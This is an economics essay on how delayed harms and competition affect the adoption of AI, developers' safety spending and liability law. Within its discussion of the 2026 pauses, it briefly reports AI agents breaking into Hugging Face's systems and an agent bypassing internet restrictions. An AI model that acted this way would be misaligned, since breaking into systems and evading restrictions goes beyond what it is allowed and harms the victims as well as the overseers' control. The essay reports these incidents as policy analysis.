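| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
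| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly because the danger is greatest early on, when the new technology offers the least. The slow start is partly due to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equally productive at first, so waiting initially gives up almost no output. If the new technology produced 50 percent more from the beginning, about 12 percent of industries should adopt it at once.

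Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because the possible harm grows as well. When harm grows by 3.8 percent a year and society discounts it at 4 percent, harm a century away counts for almost as much as harm today. The loss from being trapped then equals 1,050 years of the example industry's output. At a discount rate of 6 percent, it would equal only 116 years, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate being barely above the growth rate. Unlike the chemical plant's harm, which stayed at $1 billion however late it came, a harm that grows with the economy may lose little of its present value through delay.

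### A tax before the harm

The firms in this model discount the future at the same rate as society, but they still adopt too early because they would bear only part of the damage. If firms in the example industry expected to bear two-thirds of the damage, they would adopt once the yearly gain exceeded 61 percent of output rather than 96 percent.

A tax on using the technology can correct this. The right tax is μ × λ × η times the present value of the damage that would fall on others. In this case, the tax starts at 36 percent of the industry's output and falls to 15 percent if twenty years pass without a disaster. The firm pays while it uses the technology, so it can't escape the tax by closing before the harm appears.

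To set such a tax, a government would need to know how much damage each industry might do. A single rate for all industries works only if those most dangerous to society are also those whose firms would suffer most. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest social media may be an exception, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

They also examined a *regulatory sandbox*, which here means that the government bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaves the others free to adopt it. Unlike a uniform tax, this can change the order in which industries adopt the technology. In their model, if firms in every industry bear less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. Combining a sandbox with a tax generally works better than either policy alone.

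### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024) objected to this assumption, which he called "lab learning", in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his own model, people discover harm only by using AI, and they discover it sooner if they use it more widely.

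In an example with invented numbers, an AI system used everywhere brings benefits of $12 billion a year. There is a 50 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $25 billion of damage a year. On average, society would lose $0.5 billion a year, so without any chance to learn whether the system is harmful, society should not adopt it.

Suppose now that society can choose again after one year. Under learning by use, the chance of discovering a real harm in that year equals the share of the economy that uses the system. Under lab learning, the chance is 50 percent regardless of use. The table shows the average undiscounted result over two years, in billions of dollars.

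| First-year choice | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 5.50 | −1.00 | 2.25 | −1.00 |
| Adopt in half the economy | 2.50 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.88 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

If people learn whether the system is harmful by using it, and can reverse their decision, they should adopt it everywhere. They lose $0.5 billion on average in the first year but find out for certain whether it is harmful. There is a 50% chance that it is safe, in which case they gain $12 billion in the second year. Otherwise, they stop using it. If they cannot reverse their decision, they should start with half the economy. If a laboratory can find the harm, they should wait, whether or not they can reverse their decision.

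The two models differ mainly on whether time alone produces evidence. They largely agree on irreversibility. Gans also found that irreversible adoption should start more slowly when AI already looks worth adopting on average, however people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman wrote that they modeled learning as independent of use mostly for simplicity, and they suggested that later work study trials in a few industries.

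Each assumption suits some harms better than others. In a laboratory, researchers can test whether a model helps people write malicious software, but it is much harder to test how a generation of pupils will study once they all have an AI tutor, because that depends on how pupils and schools adapt. Gans also pointed out that society has less need to learn quickly if it can repair the damage cheaply, for instance through better cybersecurity or support for workers who lose their jobs.

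In both models, a lack of bad news counts as good news, which is a weakness when harms are delayed. If harm from the technology in Acemoglu and Lensman's example could not become visible for twenty years, twenty years without visible harm would leave the chance of a disaster at 20 percent instead of lowering it to 8.4 percent. In Gans's model, wider use would then expose more people without giving earlier warning. His argument for speed is therefore strongest for problems such as break-ins by AI agents, which were discovered within months and can be stopped by a developer withdrawing a model. It is much weaker for a gradual loss of human influence, or for models whose weights anyone can keep.

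### How much is it worth spending to avoid extinction?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that developers will build it. His calculation starts from the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. US government agencies use about $10 million. A person should therefore be willing to pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over ten years, it is about 12 percent of output per person each year.

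That amount is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, but money may remove only some of it. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He found that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the danger were twenty years away, society should spend 10.2 percent a year, because it would have more years in which to spend.

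Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude everyone not yet born. When he counted one future generation as large as the present population, the main result rose to 29.5 percent and the average to 18.4 percent.

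The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life relative to one year's income, which would overstate the value of life tenfold.

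If both are measured in years, Jones's formula gives zero spending for his main case. It gives 15.8 percent of GDP only if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if the risk is 5 percent. Counting future generations also changes the result much more than it does in his paper. With a 1 percent risk, the formula implies that society should spend nothing if it counts only people alive today, but about 5 percent of GDP a year if it also counts one future generation.

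Jones's more modest conclusion, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, may still be right. According to Gilson (2026), that would be more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years, it would cost each person about $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers that risk by 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of it. Nobody has measured how much it would remove, so the case for spending depends on a judgement about how well safety research works. Shulman and Thornley have also argued that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

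### Would explosive growth or extinction raise interest rates?

Jones discounted the future at about 1 percent a year. Market rates should be far higher if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. If pure time preference is 1 percent, μ in the Ramsey rule is 1 and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the real interest rate becomes

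1% + 1 × 30% = 31%

The prospect of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about 2 percentage points, just as a firm's yearly chance of disappearing adds a similar amount to its discount rate.

A discount rate of 31 percent would make most spending on prevention look unjustified. A $1 billion harm in ten years has a present value of $820 million at 2 percent but only $67 million at 31 percent. Discounting this heavily would be reasonable for property damage, but not for deaths if the value of a life rose with incomes, as Freeman and Groom recommended. If that value grew by 30 percent a year along with incomes, deaths in ten years that would be valued at $1 billion today would have a present value of $926 million at the 31 percent rate.

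The higher rate is also a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing extinction itself. If humanity may not survive, it makes sense to spend less on preventing a cancer that takes forty years to develop. But removing the risk of extinction also removes the reason for the higher rate. If that rate were used anyway, a greater risk of extinction would count as a reason to spend less on preventing it.

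Interest rates are still far below this level. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Three years later, Freeman and Groom's review put the yield on thirty-year inflation-linked British bonds at only about 2.2 percent. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

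Interest rates could be low even if investors take AI seriously. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that growth might not raise rates if it brought new products that kept extra money valuable, or if people cared only about their income relative to others'. Greater uncertainty about future incomes could also lower rates by leading people to save more.

News about AI seems to move interest rates, but in the opposite direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved when leading developers released major models, using 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the paper's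 simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or an economy so rich that savings no longer matter, since investors would have no use for a bond in either case.

Yields could also fall without investors becoming more pessimistic about growth. Gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. However, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after developers released closed models but rose after they released models with published weights.

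These movements are too small to change the case for prevention much. A fall in the interest rate from 2 to 1.9 percent raises the present value of a harm thirty years away by about 3 percent. So far, expectations about AI have not pushed up interest rates in a way that makes prevention look less worthwhile.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before they know which of these models fits it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or unable to prevent the harm. The choice resembles the one about the suspected $400 million hazard, where the option value of waiting justified delay only if the chance of being too late was below 20 percent.

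Bengio described two kinds of policy that could ease the dilemma. The first requires particular safeguards once specific evidence of danger appears, and the second requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first lets society benefit from AI in the meantime, which fits Gans's argument, but it works only if the evidence appears in time to act on it. The second is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox. It suits harms that appear late or are hard to reverse, if tests before release can detect them.

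Governments can also pay for evidence to arrive sooner. In the example with lab learning, waiting is worth $2.75 billion if the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of finding the harm. If the laboratory were certain to find it, waiting would be worth $6 billion, so society should be willing to pay up to $3.25 billion for the better test. Waiting would then be worth more than even the fastest adoption in the table, which is worth $5.5 billion. For slow harms, the most useful tests may be those for early signs, such as a fall in the number of growths that doctors find when they work without AI.

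## Do AI developers spend too little on safety, and is delay the reason?

AI developers probably spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but they disclose so little that outsiders cannot measure the shortfall. Delay is unlikely to be the main reason. Most of the known harms that developers failed to prevent in 2026 appeared within months, and the companies cite competition.

### What developers spend

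Epoch AI, a research institute, divides Anthropic's spending into computing for research, other computing, and everything else. It has no separate figure for safety.

Safety staff are easier to count than safety spending. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is at most 3.4 percent of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and counted generously, including temporary fellows. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, three of the companies called the estimates too low but would not supply their own. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its safety staff missed many people because all its main teams work on safety.

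Anthropic has a point, because it is hard to say what counts as safety spending. Teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests prevents harm and also makes the product easier to sell. Guarding a model against theft protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. A headcount also leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use and the revenue a company gives up when it postpones a release. Such a delay may be the company's most expensive precaution.

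*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, uses another measure, the share of each company's publications that concern safety. The share had risen slightly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had fallen at Anthropic, but Finke did not search a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. Companies also keep secret most of the work that improves their best models, so the share is a poor guide to their budgets.

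The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked nine developers how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five answered the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Seven outside experts then graded all nine companies on evidence up to early June.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
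| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling far more capable systems, than on current harms. This fits the idea that developers neglect distant harms, but it could also be because scientists know least about what works in existential safety, or because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. The grades also reflect the panel's view of what companies should do, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI.

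### How much would be enough?

If each of the 373 people costs $3 million a year in pay and computing, the four companies would spend about $1.1 billion a year on safety. Jones's more modest recommendation, 1 percent of US GDP, comes to more than $310 billion. Even if Glass.ai missed nine safety workers in ten, the companies would spend less than 4 percent of that.

This comparison may exaggerate the shortfall, because Jones's figure is for the whole country. A more useful question is what another $1 billion would have to achieve. If a life is worth $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending the $1 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least one in 3.4 million. If that chance is 1 percent, the spending has to reduce it by only one part in 34,000.

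Nobody can measure such a small change, and people who think the risk is negligible can reasonably reject the calculation. But governments have paid a great deal to reduce risks smaller than 1 percent. Jones estimated that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

### Racing towards a prize

Competition can lead a developer to spend too little on safety even if the harm would appear the next day. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into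 speed.

If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a simplified example with invented numbers, safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion. If anyone builds AGI, there is a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because it would expect to lose $20 billion (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100).

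If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out of the race expects to lose $60 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only $40 billion (0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100). So it joins, and would join even if the extra haste raised the chance of catastrophe to 73 percent. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, but neither gains by stopping alone.

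Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but makes it safer only when there are few firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), they concluded that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", the conditions in which firms invest despite expected losses.

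### How much of the race is impatience?

Gan (2026) tried to separate racing from discounting in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three developers choose how much of their computing to use to make AI more capable. Slowing down lowers the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. Gan calculated how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard over the whole race before a racing developer would accept it.

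The answer was 8.25 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 came from discounting, because a developer wants its reward sooner. Another 0.5 came from the externality, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 came from the wish to beat rivals. A rule that slowed all three developers together would be worthwhile for them if it reduced the danger by only 0.25 points.

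These figures are illustrative. Gan took an 18-month race and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a published scenario. He then made the contest just strong enough for developers to use half their computing for research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two causes do not. The split among the three causes therefore depends heavily on his assumption that developers discount at 3 percent a year. The table shows his calculation repeated with higher rates.

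| Developers' yearly discount rate | Due to discounting | Due to the externality | Due to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 12% | 1 | 2 | 5.25 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 5 | 0.75 |

If investors want a 30 percent return, as they often do from young companies, impatience and the externality would explain almost the whole race. But this impatience is for the prize, so developers would hurry even if they gave full weight to distant harms.

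Gan's model also suggests that safety budgets only partly measure prevention. In the model, requiring each developer to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5 percent lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the developers raced faster. A shared limit on speed lowered the chance to 6 percent with no increase in the share of computing devoted to safety.

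### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can lead AI developers to release systems too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But if the two systems are similar, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, and both may release later than would be best for them jointly.

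This second effect requires harm to appear quickly. If harm took ten years to appear, a firm could not learn about it from a rival's release in time, so the firm would have less reason to wait. Delayed harm could therefore make a race more likely even if firms did not discount the future.

Choi and his co-authors also found that a firm without rivals must pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit if it is to release a system at the right time. Suppose that a safe system earns its developer $2 billion and gives customers another $6 billion of value, while an unsafe one does $40 billion of harm. Society gains from a release if the chance of harm is below 16.7 percent. The developer receives a quarter of the benefit, so it would choose the same limit if it had to pay for a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion. If it had to pay the full $40 billion, it would release the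 system only if the chance was below 4.8 percent, and society would lose some useful products.

### Customers who pay for safety

Developers also have customers who do not want their chatbots to insult people or give bad legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, but the provider can charge them more for a safer model, so it has a reason to improve safety even if nobody can sue it.

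The incentive is incomplete because the provider shares the gains with its customers. If it can recover 40 percent of what they save, spending another dollar on safety is worthwhile for the provider only if it saves customers at least $2.50, although the industry would benefit from any saving above $1. Tsoy concluded that the provider may spend too little, while competition generally leads its customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

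The model covers routine accidents but not catastrophes. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that does not mislead its customers, because misled customers would go elsewhere. It has no such reason to pay for research into controlling the AI systems of 2040, or for protecting strangers from cyberattacks today. Developers who respond to customer demand are therefore likely to neglect harms to outsiders, whether immediate or delayed.

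### The case that developers spend enough

Developers already have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it would ruin or kill them too. Some people conclude that the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do, and that more research would help more than taxes or liability. But sharing the risk does not guarantee that developers will be careful enough. In both the Bueno de Mesquita and Gan models, a catastrophe hurts every firm in the race, and the firms race anyway.

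A developer's own loss is also tiny compared with everyone else's. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price. Spending another $1 billion on prevention is worthwhile for its shareholders if it lowers the chance of losing everything by about one in 1,100. For American society, a reduction of one in 3.4 million is enough. Adding the lives of 10,000 employees at $10 million each would raise the company's stake only to $1.2 trillion.

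A better objection comes from *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024), which argued that markets usually produce too little innovation because inventors receive only part of the benefit of their work. Strict rules or heavy liability could make this worse, as in the example of the developer that must pay for all the harm. Competition may also make AI safer as a by-product, since customers who want help with programming want a system that does what they ask. The paper cited nuclear power as a warning. American regulators had limited it to "proven reactor concepts" by 1962, and the industry then settled on a design that even people at the time did not consider the safest or most efficient.

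Bryan and Teodoridis accepted, however, that firms will race to market regardless of safety if they get the rewards and escape liability. Their main argument also applies to safety research, which is a kind of innovation. If Anthropic discovers a better way to detect deception in AI models, its rivals can use it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists this among the reasons developers may do too little safety research. It also points out that a serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has a reason to leave some of the cost of preventing one to the others. Society could therefore have both too little AI innovation overall and too little safety research.

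### What the events of 2026 suggest

Developers did respond to harms that came to light quickly. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

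These pauses fit the view that companies act when harm is prompt and traceable. They were more than symbolic, because they slowed the companies in a close race. But they delayed new products only briefly. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that both companies had recently released new models when Anthropic went public in November.

The pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI had not prevented an attack that its victim discovered within days, and this failure was more likely due to haste, overconfidence or the hope of escaping blame than to discounting. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, gave another explanation when he resigned. According to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blamed the industry's culture and argued that rules alone would not fix it.

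Changes in company policy point more clearly to competition. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new condition depends on rivals' progress, not on when any harm would appear. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn such pledges, and that some of the four companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do. However, a company that simply wanted to save money might also blame its rivals, because that sounds better than admitting it wants to spend less on safety.

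Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that they would support slowing down if other leading companies, including those in China, verifiably did the same. A developer under pressure from competitors would want a rule requiring this, because it could then slow down without falling behind, whereas one that cared little about distant harm would have no reason to want it. But the companies risk little by making this offer while an agreement remains unlikely, and rules can also protect leading companies from new competitors.

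AI companies neglect some immediate harms too. Their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release, concentrate on severe risks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These frameworks cover surveillance and sexual images made without consent much less. Companies may deal with these harms through their rules for users, so a gap in a framework does not prove that they spend nothing on them. But in January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were openly making sexualised images of real people, and xAI restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries had objected. Delay cannot explain that failure, because the harm was immediate, but an externality can, because the harm fell on the people in the images.

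### What data would separate delay from competition?

Delay and competition would often lead to the same low spending, so researchers could not separate their effects using total safety budgets, even if every developer published one. They would need to compare how spending changes when only the delay or only the level of competition changes.

| Comparison | If delay is the cause | If competition is the cause |
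|---|---|---|
| Two harms with equal expected cost and liability, one of which appears later | Less spending on the later harm | Similar spending on both |
| Before and after a rival releases a strong model | Little change | Shorter tests or less safety work |
| Before and after a developer gains a large lead | Little change | Longer tests or more safety work |
| Before and after a rule makes developers pay sooner for the same harm | More spending | Little change |

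For the first comparison, companies would need to record each safety project's cost, the harm it is meant to prevent, when that harm might occur and who would bear it. They could give these records to an auditor in confidence. The second and third comparisons need only the dates of major releases and the number of days each model spent in testing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the competitive prediction in a simplified setting, but real release schedules would be stronger evidence.

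Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* already includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could use it to check whether the share of safety jobs rose after the break-ins became public, and whether it fell after a rival's release. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and job postings don't directly measure spending. Still, the archive shows which jobs each company was trying to fill before anyone knew how the year would turn out.

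## Which laws and contracts make firms count delayed harm today?

A law can make a firm take delayed harm seriously by increasing what the firm will later have to pay, making that payment more certain, or charging the firm something now. These tools address different causes of underinvestment in prevention, and each has a weakness.

| Why the firm spends too little | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
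| It discounts a late payment | Interest on damages | Worthless if the firm has closed |
| The deadline for suing passes first | Longer deadlines | Old evidence disappears anyway |
| It will be unable to pay | Compulsory insurance, bonds and funds | Insurers struggle with slow harms |
| It will probably not be caught | Multiplied damages | Firms have more reason to hide evidence |
| Its managers will have left | Deferred pay and clawbacks | They last for years, not decades |
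| Several of these at once | Safety rules, audits and incident reports | Regulators may not know what is safe |

### Interest on damages

Suppose a court awards damages D after T years and adds interest at a yearly rate r. The firm then pays D(1 + r)ᵀ. If the firm discounts at the same rate, the present value of the payment is

D(1 + r)ᵀ / (1 + r)ᵀ = D

so it gains nothing by paying late.

Interest that runs from the date of the harm cancels the effect of the delay from discovery, attribution and litigation. Interest that runs from the date of the act also cancels the effect of the latency, but then D has to be the harm's present value at the date of the act, or the firm pays too much. In the chemical example, thirty years of interest at 3 percent on the full $1 billion would produce a bill of $2.4 billion. A firm that discounts at 3 percent would then spend $39.1 million on prevention, as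 if the harm were immediate, when the right amount is $30.3 million.

Adding interest to damages is a poor way to correct for a firm's impatience. To make a firm that discounts at 12 percent spend the right amount on prevention, a court would have to add interest at 8.7 percent from the date of the act, which would turn the $1 billion harm into a bill of $12.3 billion. Few chemical firms could pay that. Interest also doesn't correct for the chance that a firm will close before it has to pay. If the chemical firm had a 2 percent chance of closing each year, it would value the bill at only 0.55D, even if the court calculated the interest correctly.

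American courts rarely go even this far. Shapira and Zingales explain that most states cap the interest courts can add for the time before a judgment, and that victims' lawyers seldom fight for it because they concentrate on winning a large settlement. The Ohio rule that applied to DuPont required victims to show they had tried to settle and the company had not.

Most courts that award interest use simple interest, which is calculated only on the original sum. At 5 percent, a $100 million award grows to $180 million over sixteen years. A firm that invested the $100 million over that time at 5 percent, compounded annually, would have $218 million, so it would keep $38 million after paying the award.

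Shapira and Zingales want courts to award interest more readily and to compound it at the rate the company pays its lenders. Victims waiting for their money are much like lenders, because they lose if the company fails. But unlike lenders, they cannot forbid the company to pay out its cash as dividends. Shapira and Zingales therefore suggest that judges could restrict dividends and share buybacks before a trial decides liability. This would protect victims better than interest, but it would also tie up the money of some firms that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

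### Longer deadlines

A statute of repose, which bars lawsuits after a fixed period, can expire before an illness appears. For this reason, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lengthened the deadline for some injuries. It covers products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble says AI developers should be treated as manufacturers.

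Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for them to meet the ten-year deadline. Older products keep the previous ten-year limit, even for injuries that appear slowly. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses a French case referred to the EU's highest court over whether that older limit was compatible with the right to an effective remedy when a disease develops slowly.

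If the chemical firm's $1 billion harm appeared after twenty years, the firm would spend nothing on prevention under a ten-year limit. Under a 25-year limit, it would spend $33.2 million if it discounted at 3 percent and $16.5 million at 12 percent. If the harm appeared after thirty years, the firm would spend nothing under either limit. Many victims of a new material that caused disease as slowly as asbestos would also be too late to sue.

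The directive also makes some cases easier to prove, which may matter more for AI. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

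The directive still does not cover several kinds of AI harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. A company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its systems, nor could a doctor who had lost a skill. The directive also exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

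Another exemption, especially important for slow harms, lets a producer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence. For software, the relevant time includes the whole period when the producer can still update it. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers therefore cannot rely on what scientists knew at release if they have since learned more.

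Under the revised Paris and Vienna conventions, victims of a nuclear accident have thirty years to claim for death or injury and ten years for other damage. The plant's operator must pay whether or not it was at fault, and must hold insurance or another financial guarantee. However, a longer deadline can make insurance harder to buy. Private insurers were reluctant to cover injury claims made after the tenth year, so some governments agreed to cover those themselves.

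Britain kept the old ten-year limit when it left the EU. The Law Commission, which advises on the law of England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Deadlines for such claims currently vary by state.

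### When does insurance make firms safer?

Compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay for harm, but it can also make firms careless because they have less reason to avoid a loss, which economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if insurers do enough to offset moral hazard, for example by inspecting their customers, charging the riskiest more or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews when insurers do enough.

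Insurers make more effort if they have a few large customers instead of thousands of small ones. According to people in the industry cited in the paper, policies above roughly $100 million receive far more attention. Insurers also do better if they specialise in one industry, and best if their customers own them. Customers of these insurers, called *mutuals*, share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor each other.

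The liability rule also affects whether insurers cut their costs by preventing harm or by preventing successful lawsuits. Some cyber insurers, for instance, have helped clients hire lawyers who conceal damaging information. Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove negligence, so lawyers have less to dispute and preventing harm becomes the better investment.

Some of the best evidence comes from insurance for underground fuel tanks. One American state stopped paying for cleanups from a public fund, and station owners had to buy private insurance. Leaks then fell by more than 20 percent, according to *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. The fund had charged careful and careless owners the same. Private insurers charged more for old tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them.

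An insurer can check a tank's age today, even if the leak is years away, but many slow harms have no indicator as useful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways a long delay defeats an insurer's usual methods. Making the customer pay part of each loss is useless if the customer no longer exists by then. Premium increases that follow a claim come decades too late to change behaviour. The employee who sets the premium may also set it too low, to sell more policies, because a successor will deal with the claims.

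However, if an insurer can observe prevention, it can reward a firm immediately with a lower premium, which no later payment can do. An insurer that offered occurrence cover would charge the chemical firm far less for a safer plant. The firm would save that money this year, so it would want the saving even with a 12 percent discount rate.

### Bonds and compensation funds

A firm can instead deposit money in advance and get it back if no harm occurs. This guarantees payment but does not make the firm less impatient. A deposit of $412 million that earned 3 percent would grow to $1 billion in thirty years, enough to cover the chemical firm's harm. But if the firm discounts at 12 percent, getting the $1 billion back is worth only $33 million to it today. It would therefore still spend $5.1 million on prevention, the same as if it were certain to be billed later. Tying up the money would also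 lose the firm about $379 million in present value, many times the cost of proper prevention.

Smaller bonds can still be useful, because they drive out firms that planned never to pay. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that when Texas began requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds, about 6 percent of them left the market. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Well blowouts and water contamination then fell sharply.

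A compensation fund that charges every firm the same rate gives none of them a reason to be careful. The US oil spill fund, for example, raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. The EU directive lets member states use funds, preferably without public money, to compensate people when the responsible company is insolvent or has closed. Such a fund would help victims, but it needs to be combined with safety rules.

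### Insurance for AI

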